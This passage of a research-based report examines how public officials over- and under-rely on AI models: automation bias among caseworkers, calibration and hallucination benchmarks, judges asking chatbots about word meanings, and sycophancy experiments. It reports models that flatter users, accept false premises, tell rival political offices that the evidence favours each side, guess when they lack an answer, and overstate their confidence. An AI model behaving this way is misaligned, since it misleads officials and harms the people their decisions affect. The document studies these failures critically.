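The averages hide what happened when a suggestion was wrong. The models had produced a usable wrong answer for only 35 of the questions, so the team compared results on those alone:

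| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

A wrong suggestion halved the caseworkers' accuracy, to slightly below chance. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by more than a wrong one lowered it, so a chatbot could mislead people often and still raise their average score.

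The result for easy questions is the most worrying, because most caseworkers knew those answers until the chatbot contradicted them. It is also the least certain, since it comes from only four questions, which the team classified as easy because the unaided group had done well on them. Some of that group's success must have been luck, which makes the fall look steeper than it was. But luck is unlikely to explain all of a fall from 75% to 30%.

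The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. More than half had an almost perfect chatbot, which left fewer differences to notice, but 26 had one that was wrong at least 12 times in 45. The caseworkers reported following the suggestions about 70% of the time, and how often they agreed did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. It depended more on the person, since those who had agreed often before kept agreeing. Years of experience made little difference to how well they did.

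As far as the published design shows, nobody told the caseworkers which of their answers were right, so they had little to learn from. Many offices have the same problem. A benefits officer who wrongly cuts a payment finds out only if the claimant appeals or an auditor happens to check the file.

The team had also asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other outside tools, so the experiment measures whether they could spot a wrong answer from memory. It does not show whether they would have checked the manual, and failing to check is the other half of automation bias. With a manual and enough time, they might have done much better. But 37% of them failed a question meant to check that they were reading carefully, and a caseworker who skims the questions may not look up the rules either.

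Other features of the experiment make it hard to apply its exact figures to government staff. These caseworkers advise applicants on a dozen or more programmes, whereas the government workers who decide SNAP claims have more training in SNAP's rules and should be harder to mislead. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the caseworkers said only about half of them resembled their daily work. The wrong suggestions were the most plausible available, so an average chatbot error might do less damage. In real use, staff also have to write a question and read a longer answer. A working chatbot that the company Nava built for such caseworkers got 85% of a set of questions right in multiple-choice form, but only 76% when it had to write out its answers.

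### When people reject right answers

Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Their accuracy rose steadily with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and then began to level off. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got only 65% of the hard questions right, although copying every suggestion would have given them 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", and think that as chatbots improve, people ignoring right answers will be a much larger problem than people following wrong ones.

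The researchers suspect that caseworkers kept their own answers because they didn't trust the chatbot. That is plausible, but such distrust is hard to distinguish from ordinary good sense. The caseworkers had no way of knowing that their chatbot was perfect. A caseworker who remembered a rule differently had a reason to keep her answer, and with a less accurate chatbot she would sometimes have been right to.

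Psychologists call this kind of resistance algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Beck and colleagues summarise research in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still outperformed humans. The consequences can be as serious as those of automation bias. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

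The West Point experiment seems at first to show that aversion is by far the more common error. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and comparable members of the public did so in 9%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials.

The 45% probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues count correct advice as rejected if the person did not switch to it. They write that they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of trials is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. In that case, many of the "rejections" came from people whose first answer was already correct. They also say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in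 one's own answer.

The finding on wrong advice is more robust. Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials where the AI's advice was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task. They estimated that cadets followed the advice 8% of the time and the public 18%. They think military training and courses on AI may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The public sample came from nine countries in 2022, and the cadets came from one academy in 2025. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice.

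People's stated views of AI do not reliably predict which error they will make. In the emissions experiment, participants who had expressed more sceptical views of AI a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate. But Romeo and Conti describe a study of radiologists who rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, yet still relied on it. Their review also includes three studies that found no automation bias. People in those studies tended instead to follow advice that matched what they already believed.

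### What decides which error prevails

How often officials accept wrong answers depends partly on how often the tool is wrong. If it is right 95 times in 100, an official has 95 chances to reject a right answer and only five to accept a wrong one. As models improve, a larger share of officials' mistakes will therefore come from rejecting right answers, even if officials behave as they do now. The wrong answers still matter, because accepting one may cause a family to lose its food benefits, while rejecting a right one may lead to an afternoon of unnecessary checking.

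Whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own also matters, and may explain much of the difference between the caseworkers and the cadets. The caseworkers saw the suggestion before committing to an answer. The cadets had to answer first, and then mostly kept their answer. Romeo and Conti report that in other studies, too, people who see the AI's judgment first are more likely to repeat its errors, while people who judge first may cling to their own view even when the AI is right. Most generative AI tools put officials in the caseworkers' position, because officials start by asking for an answer or a draft.

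People also go along with automation when they trust it more than their own judgment, a finding that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, traces to research from 1992. Confidence in one's own judgment is only useful if one knows the subject, and even expertise gave only some protection in an experiment in Romeo and Conti's review, where 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's assessment beside them. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. The Los Angeles caseworkers' years of service may have helped them so little because people who cover a dozen programmes rarely become expert in any of them.

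In the public survey from which Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group, people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew a lot best balanced the two. If officials are similar, a short introduction to AI could move some of them from rejecting its advice to relying on it too much.

The effort each choice takes probably matters too. The emissions experiment suggests that more wrong drafts will be accepted when accepting a draft takes one click and rejecting it means writing a new one. Time pressure should make this worse, but the evidence is mixed. Romeo and Conti cite experiments in which people with less time to decide relied more on the AI, though less so on spatial reasoning tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* also concludes from conflicting studies that the effect of time pressure may depend on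 the task.

An office can easily accept wrong advice and reject right advice at the same time. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public but followed right advice no more often, and the caseworkers made both errors in the same sitting. General warnings to be more sceptical are unlikely to fix this, because a caseworker who can't tell which of the chatbot's suggestions are wrong will also reject many that are right.

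## Why officials think the model knows more than it does

The Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell whether a chatbot was accurate or poor, even after seeing 45 of its suggestions. An official who reads a single answer has less evidence to judge by. She may wrongly believe that the model understands the matter, or that she now understands it herself.

An official who believes that a language model understands a subject is, in practice, predicting that it will also get the next question right, even if the facts are a little different. If she believes that she understands the subject herself, she is predicting how well she would manage without the model. Both predictions can be wrong even when the answer in front of her is true. She can consider them without settling whether a language model understands anything, which philosophers dispute.

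### Believing that one understands

People overestimated their own understanding long before chatbots existed. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write a step-by-step explanation of how a device works and rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower because trying to explain the device had exposed gaps in their understanding. The effect was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, where people notice if they can't come up with the name.

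One explanation Rozenblit and Keil gave was that people confuse what they can see with what they know. Someone looking at a device can work out parts of it on the spot and mistakes this for knowledge. A clear paragraph on a screen may have the same effect. An officer who can follow every sentence about cash gifts feels that she knows the rule, but she might struggle to say which gifts the benefits scheme ignores. This stretches the finding, since they did not study benefits rules. The officer could test herself by closing the window and writing the rule down.

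Mayer, Schlögl and Castello (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, looked for a related effect that they call the illusion of expertise. Knowledge workers did a writing task with and without generative AI, then reported how confident they were in the result and how responsible they felt for it. The first results showed significant differences, but this was a pre-study. Self-reports alone also can't demonstrate an illusion, because greater confidence is justified if the AI improved the text. Researchers have to compare people's confidence with the measured quality of their work.

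### Judging an answer by how it reads

That comparison is easier for beliefs about the model, because researchers can check which of its answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers to exam or trivia questions, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which chatbot users normally don't see.

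They scored both sets of judgments by how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75–78%, while the judgments of the 122 people who read the ordinary explanations scored 59–60%. Most of the information in those probabilities therefore never reached the reader.

People were also too confident in the answers to the exam questions. This may be partly because the team chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high. The models got only 50–55% of them right, so anyone used to a better chatbot would look overconfident on this set. The choice of questions less easily explains why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

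In a second experiment, with another 179 people, the team varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure". That is sensible if models hedge when they are likely to be wrong, but Sadi and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly didn't. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the model's confidence. The extra text did not help them spot errors. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference too small to mean much.

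Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In these cases, people judged the model's answers better, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most of them didn't know the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the exam-question experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. An official may know her field better than these participants knew theirs, but she is most likely to consult the assistant on points she doesn't know. An accurate warning that an answer is doubtful is therefore much more useful to her if she can look the matter up.

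Well-presented reasoning can also mislead. When a colleague explains clearly how she reached a conclusion, that is some evidence that she knows the subject, because people who don't would find it hard to explain well. But a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked which writer was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, but three models did about as well as chance while reporting average confidence of 73–88%.

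Lee then told the models who had written what and asked them to explain their choices. One model cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, which sounds like insight, but it was the least accurate of the six and the most confident. The experiment used only three texts, all of which run against the stereotype, so it can't show how common such errors are, but it is a clear case of a model that explained its mistakes well even though its judgments were poor.

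Asking the assistant whether it is sure, as the conscientious officer did, is a poor check. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16–27 percentage points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when the same answer came from the user. They did not test the strongest commercial systems. Presenting the answer as the user's own made the models less overconfident, but models also tend to agree with users, which limits how far an official can rely on this method.

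### When the model gives a number

An official could instead ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is right. This is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be right are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and asked for this percentage with each answer. On average the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, but only 79% were right. An official who relied on those percentages would expect 12 errors in 100 answers and get 21.

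Averages can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives fifty answers with a stated confidence of 90%, and 80% of them are right. It gives another fifty with a stated confidence of 60%, and 70% are right. Its average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, but its stated confidence was ten points too high in the first group and ten points too low in the second. Researchers therefore group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This measure, the expected calibration error, is ten points in the example.

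Michael and colleagues found both overconfidence and underconfidence in models. In one task, a model was given a person's sex and current age, then asked to guess the age at which the person would die and estimate the probability that its guess was close enough. The true probability came from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' estimates averaged 34%, while the true figure was about 10%. For guesses within twenty years, they averaged 81%, while the true figure was 92%. The models lowered their estimates for harder questions, but not by enough. People make the same mistake, so an official's own sense of how hard a question is may not correct the model's error.

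On this task, the five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, followed the true probabilities much more closely than the other six, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48. All 11 models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may be better calibrated, so subtracting nine points from a current model's stated confidence would be a mistake.

### Strong on hard questions, unreliable on some easy ones

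The best models of late 2026 are very capable. AI has reached gold-medal level in the world finals of university programming and produced new results on some of the most famous problems in mathematics. An official who last tried a chatbot in 2024 probably underestimates them. But this success makes their remaining errors harder to anticipate. A person who can do research mathematics can also count the mugs in a photograph, so it is natural to assume the same of a machine.

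*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96–98% right. People who answered one question from each group, without tools, got 91% right, so these models did no worse than people on the exam as a whole.

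The models look less reliable when they have to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get all four variants of a question right on four tries each, and the five best models averaged 86%. When one of the stronger models failed a group, it was usually because of just one of the four variants. So an official who tries the assistant on one version of a question learns less than she might think about how it will handle another.

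An official's own sense of what is easy is little help in judging what a model can do. Across 19 kinds of task, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in images. About 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading a picture, which should worry offices that give an assistant scanned forms, handwritten notes or photographs.

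Models make fewer such errors with text, but they still make them. On text-only questions, the nine best models got between 83% and 97% of the groups right every time. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the slightly different one it was given. In the same way, a model could apply the old version of a benefits rule that changed last month.

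Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so officials should expect lower failure rates than these on easy questions in general. The uneven pattern matters more for an office than the exact rates.

### Guessing when the answer is missing

A model would be much easier to judge if it said so whenever it didn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how far they do this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the company's test in *AA-Omniscience*. The test began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. The company defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of questions it answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

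Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they can't answer a question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which covers the current version of the test, gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly than Astra does.

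In an invented example, two assistants each know the answers to 80 out of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 20, or about one question, and the second on 59%, or about twelve. The first assistant's definite answers are therefore right 99% of the time and the second's 87%. Both look equally knowledgeable to an officer who asks only questions whose answers both assistants know.

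However, a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, presumably because it declines many questions. The test also measures what a model can recall, whereas an assistant that searches the office's manual should have to guess less often, at least where the manual contains the answer.

Offices should also be careful with a vendor's figures. OpenAI first put the hallucination rate of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at 4.2%, then changed it to 2% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a rate of 51% for the same model. The 2% and 51% rates measure different things, so both could be correct, and a buyer needs to ask what each is a percentage of.

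### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Some judges have consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words, a subject on which the model's knowledge is unusually hard to assess. American courts often give the words of a contract or statute their ordinary meaning, the one a typical speaker would understand. They usually look for it in dictionaries, which list possible meanings but rarely settle a borderline case.

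In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the American South, proposed that courts consider asking language models what words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a man had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. The two sides disagreed over whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy, according to the opinion reprinted in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024). Newsom and a clerk asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and both replied that it could be. The court decided the case on another ground, so the answers did not affect the outcome. Newsom concluded that such models "have promise" for this work, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*.

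He argued mainly that the models learn from vast amounts of everyday writing, so they should reflect how people ordinarily use words. He added that they take context into account and that anyone can use them cheaply. He also considered the objections that models hallucinate, that they may miss the speech of people who write little online, and that lawyers might try different prompts until they get the answer they want.

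Newsom returned to the subject that September in *United States v. Deleon*, where the question was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the victim. He ran a "mini experiment", described in Greenberg Traurig's *'Sequel' Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024), in which he gave three models the same query ten times each. The replies varied in wording but were much the same in substance, and he thought ordinary people's answers would vary in a similar way.

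Chatbots are better suited to questions about what common words mean than to questions about a court docket or a local benefits rule, because their training text contains many examples of how people use those words. It is still risky to treat an answer as a report of that usage, since the model does not count examples before it replies and may produce something closer to a dictionary entry or a lawyer's opinion. Thirty replies from three models are also not like the views of thirty people, because the models learned from much of the same text.

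Repeating a query also doesn't test whether the answer depends on its wording. A model can give the same reply ten times, then a different one when the judge rephrases the question. *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the format of a question about legal meaning could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that the models' answers matched people's judgments only weakly to moderately.

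Newer models may be less sensitive to how a prompt is framed, but Lee's experiment, in which models guessed a writer's age, suggests that framing still affects them. Telling the models that the three texts came from a community-college biology final significantly reduced the accuracy of the best one. Adding a sentence about how writers adapt to their audience raised another's accuracy by 21 points. Interpreting a contract is a different task, but in both the user chooses the framing and may not realise how much it affects the answer.

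Newsom defends using the models as a complement to dictionaries and other tools, not as the final authority. Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* quotes him as writing that it would be "myopic to ignore them". Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) shows that lawyers were still debating the idea two years later.

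The defence is reasonable. Dictionaries have faults too, and a judge can pick whichever definition suits the result. A model might suggest a common use of a word that the dictionary misses, and the judge can then look for real examples of it. Newsom also published his prompts and the replies, so the parties and other judges could repeat his queries and try different wording.

But a model is one source among several only if the judge consults the others and lets them change the result. An appeals judge writing a separate opinion has time to do that, but a benefits officer with thirty claims waiting usually doesn't. If she asks the assistant what her scheme means by "income" and doesn't check the manual, the assistant is her only source.

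## How prior beliefs shape the question and the reading of the answer

An officer who relies on the assistant alone may already have an opinion about the claimant. In the invented benefits case, she suspected that the man was hiding money before she typed anything. Such a belief can affect how she words her request and how she reads the reply. Both are confirmation bias in the usual sense, because they are things she does. The model's reply may also lean towards the view she has revealed, which can mislead her even if she weighs every sentence fairly.

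### The wording of the request

People checking an idea tend to look for cases that fit it rather than cases that would rule it out. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research on web searches in which people type something like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and don't notice that their wording is one-sided. Searching this way can be efficient. A fraud investigator, for example, looks for signs of fraud because most files contain none. But if she asks an assistant only for signs of fraud, she will learn little from the list about how likely fraud is.

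Few of the prompts that officials type are public. AlgorithmWatch's April 2026 article *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes a short list of prompts that the British government released after a freedom of information request. In one, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI. The question presupposes that they were slow. Kyle may have been right, but a model that answers the question as he put it will give reasons for the slowness and may not mention evidence against it.

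AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, also tested prompts of the kind an official might write. In one, a policy analyst asks the model to answer emails about regulating AI from the offices of two German politicians. The office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, supports strong rules and fears that large companies will otherwise entrench their power. The office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, fears that sweeping rules will favour firms that can afford lawyers. Both offices say they want to be evidence-based and ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to Merz's office that it favoured caution, each time with "medium" confidence.

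The evidence can't favour both. However, the prompt also asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, which invites some tailoring. The emails differed in both the party and the stated worry, so the test can't show which of these the model responded to. AlgorithmWatch describes its tests as small-scale and reports that similar changes sometimes made no difference. The tests show that such reversals happen, but not how often. An office would have to measure that by sending its own model pairs of requests that differ only in the stated view.

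A detail in the prompt that expresses no opinion can also affect the answer. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The model's stated reason was that the foundation opposes nuclear power and was unlikely to have made such an argument. Many people would instead rate the argument higher, because an argument that has persuaded its usual opponents may be unusually strong. An official would have struggled to predict this effect, so keeping her own opinion out of a request does not guarantee a neutral answer.

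### Models that agree too readily

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, probably comes largely from training. Developers adjust models partly according to which answers people prefer, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model for many users, because it had made the model too agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) reports that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

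Sycophantic replies can contain plain errors. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues added remarks such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions, where X was wrong. Models from seven families agreed with the error 64% of the time on average.

A false premise can enter through the question in the same way. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes a simulated hearing in which a model answered judges' questions from *TikTok v. Garland*. Many of its answers were impressive, but when a question contained a fabricated holding (a false account of what an earlier court had decided), the model accepted it and reasoned from it. Ho and Martin call this sycophancy, though a model that lacked accurate information about the precedent could make the same mistake. A judge who misremembers a precedent while preparing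 a real opinion runs the same risk, and a fluent argument built on her error would make the error harder to notice.

A reply can also be slanted without containing anything false, if it gives more arguments for the user's side than against it. Checking facts will not expose this slant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured it in 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. They sent each model 60 messages that described a decision and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the slant has shown no clear trend since 2024.

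Users often fail to notice sycophancy. Bo and colleagues asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair faulty models with the help of two chatbots, one built to endorse their misconceptions and the other to correct them. With the agreeable chatbot, the students kept more of their misconceptions, followed bad advice more often and did worse at the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. The sample is very small, and the agreeable chatbot was designed to be sycophantic, so an ordinary one might do less damage.

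Noticing sycophancy may not help much either. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with either a chatbot or another person. They judged the chatbot more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more trustworthy.

### Why agreement can feel like evidence

Batista and Griffiths explain how sycophancy could make even a careful reasoner overconfident. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence. One version of the rule works with odds:

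new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the belief is false)

Suppose the benefits officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the man is hiding income. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. She asks the assistant about the case three times, and each reply supports her suspicion. She assumes that a supporting reply is twice as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, so each one doubles her odds:

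| Supporting replies so far | Her odds | Her belief | What she should believe if the replies would have come either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 60% |
| One | 3 to 1 | 75% | 60% |
| Two | 6 to 1 | 86% | 60% |
| Three | 12 to 1 | 92% | 60% |

The last column applies if the assistant supported her suspicion because she had revealed it, and would have done so whether or not it was true. A supporting reply is then equally likely in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Her arithmetic is correct throughout, and her only mistake is to assume that the replies depended on whether her suspicion was true.

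Batista and Griffiths generalise the argument by describing a reasoner who has seen a little evidence, settles on one possible explanation and tells it to a chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores her explanation and gives her examples of how the world really works. As these accumulate, they fit the true explanation better than its rivals, and her belief moves towards it. A sycophantic chatbot gives her the examples she would expect if her own explanation were true. She treats them as independent evidence and becomes more confident in her original explanation, whether or not it is true.

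They also prove that such conversations don't change the average belief of a group of reasoners. Suppose 100 officers read the same thin file, which justifies 60% confidence that the claimant is hiding money. Sixty of them type in that suspicion and forty type in the opposite. After enough sycophantic replies, nearly all of them will be close to certain and much harder to persuade, but the split will still be sixty to forty, and they will have learned nothing about the claimant.

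This argument requires the officers to be unaware that the chatbot's examples are selected to suit them. Someone who knows this can discount the examples, as people discount a salesman's praise for his own product. The argument does not require the officers to want to be right or to ignore contrary evidence.

### A test with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with an adapted version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and is then shown 8, 10, 12 will feel that she was right, but the sequence also fits the true rule, so she can't use it to tell which rule is correct.

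The researchers recruited 557 people online to play three rounds with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1. In each round people saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then offered the next sequence. What varied was how it chose:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
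| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Instructed to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Its sequences followed the true rule, but they rarely made people reconsider their guesses. A fifth version praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule.

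Contradiction helped less than one might expect, and its advantage over confirmation could be due to chance. This may be because a sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "numbers that go up by two" but not "even numbers that go up", whereas a random sequence can rule out both at once. If so, asking an assistant to argue against one's view is a weaker safeguard than getting evidence from a source that had no information about that view.

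More people in the random group gave up before the end, but not enough to explain such a large gap. A more serious limitation is that everyone used some version of the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the default chatbot was worse than no chatbot.

### When sycophantic advice brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people without a chatbot, and their result surprised most experts. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in shares or how much tax someone owed under given rates. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included this leaning.

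The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's choices vary. Taking its arguments at face value should have moved them further apart. The two groups were about one standard deviation apart without the chatbot, so it removed roughly a fifth of the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow. The chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

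When the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic by telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared. Even then, people were no further apart than those who had decided alone. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people also made similar decisions whether they had talked to a chatbot, talked to a person or received no advice.

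Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the advice and allowed for its slant. More than a third of the chatbot's arguments went against the person's leaning, and people who know that chatbots tend to favor the user's view may discount some of the arguments that supported it. People who used AI at least once a week converged more than those who used it less, which fits this explanation. But the researchers did not observe any discounting, and frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

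The two experiments' results can both be true of the same chatbot because they compare it with different things. In the number puzzle, the default chatbot was far worse than unbiased evidence, while in the 30 decisions, a sycophantic chatbot was better than no advice. The chatbots also offered different kinds of help. In the puzzle, people got only number sequences and had little reason to suspect how the chatbot had chosen them, whereas in the decisions, the chatbot could do a calculation, supply a fact or point out a drawback.

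Confidence rose in both experiments. The increase was at least partly justified for the decisions with a correct answer, because people became more accurate, but it was not justified in the puzzle. An official therefore can't tell from her growing confidence whether she is learning from the assistant or only getting agreement from it.

In a benefits office, the effect probably depends on whether the model has relevant information that the officer lacks. If she is wrong about a rule that the model usually states correctly, it may correct her despite its slant. If she asks whether a particular claimant is hiding money, the model's only information about the claimant is what she has typed or uploaded, so it may repeat her suspicion with better arguments.

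The participants in both experiments were members of the public, not officials, and made quick decisions with little at stake. An official may have formed her suspicion over several weeks, may have to defend it to a supervisor, and may return to the assistant repeatedly. AlgorithmWatch quotes an interview in which Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, usually going through four or five rounds. A four-minute chat about an investment is a poor guide to the effects of such a habit. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might do more harm where a belief is part of someone's identity. Their averages could also hide a few people whom the chatbot badly misled.

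### Reading the answer selectively

Even a balanced answer can support a prior belief if the official takes from it only what suits her. Researchers call it selective adherence when people follow advice that matches a stereotype about the person concerned and override advice that does not. The inspectorate's finding of confirmation bias at West Midlands Police was about evidence in general, so experiments are a better guide to how officials treat a machine's advice.

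In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people in the Netherlands to imagine they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate and came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

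Most people overrode the score. In the first two studies, with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1% followed the score when it came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The second study also tested for selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let her go when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This is weak evidence, because the difference is statistically significant only if one ignores the possibility of an effect in the opposite direction. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. However,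 the study was too small to establish that the source of the score mattered.

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, the pattern reversed. Among those of Dutch descent, 5.0% let the low-scoring teacher go when she had a Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. The civil servants also followed the score less often when it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than when it came from consultants (8.6%).

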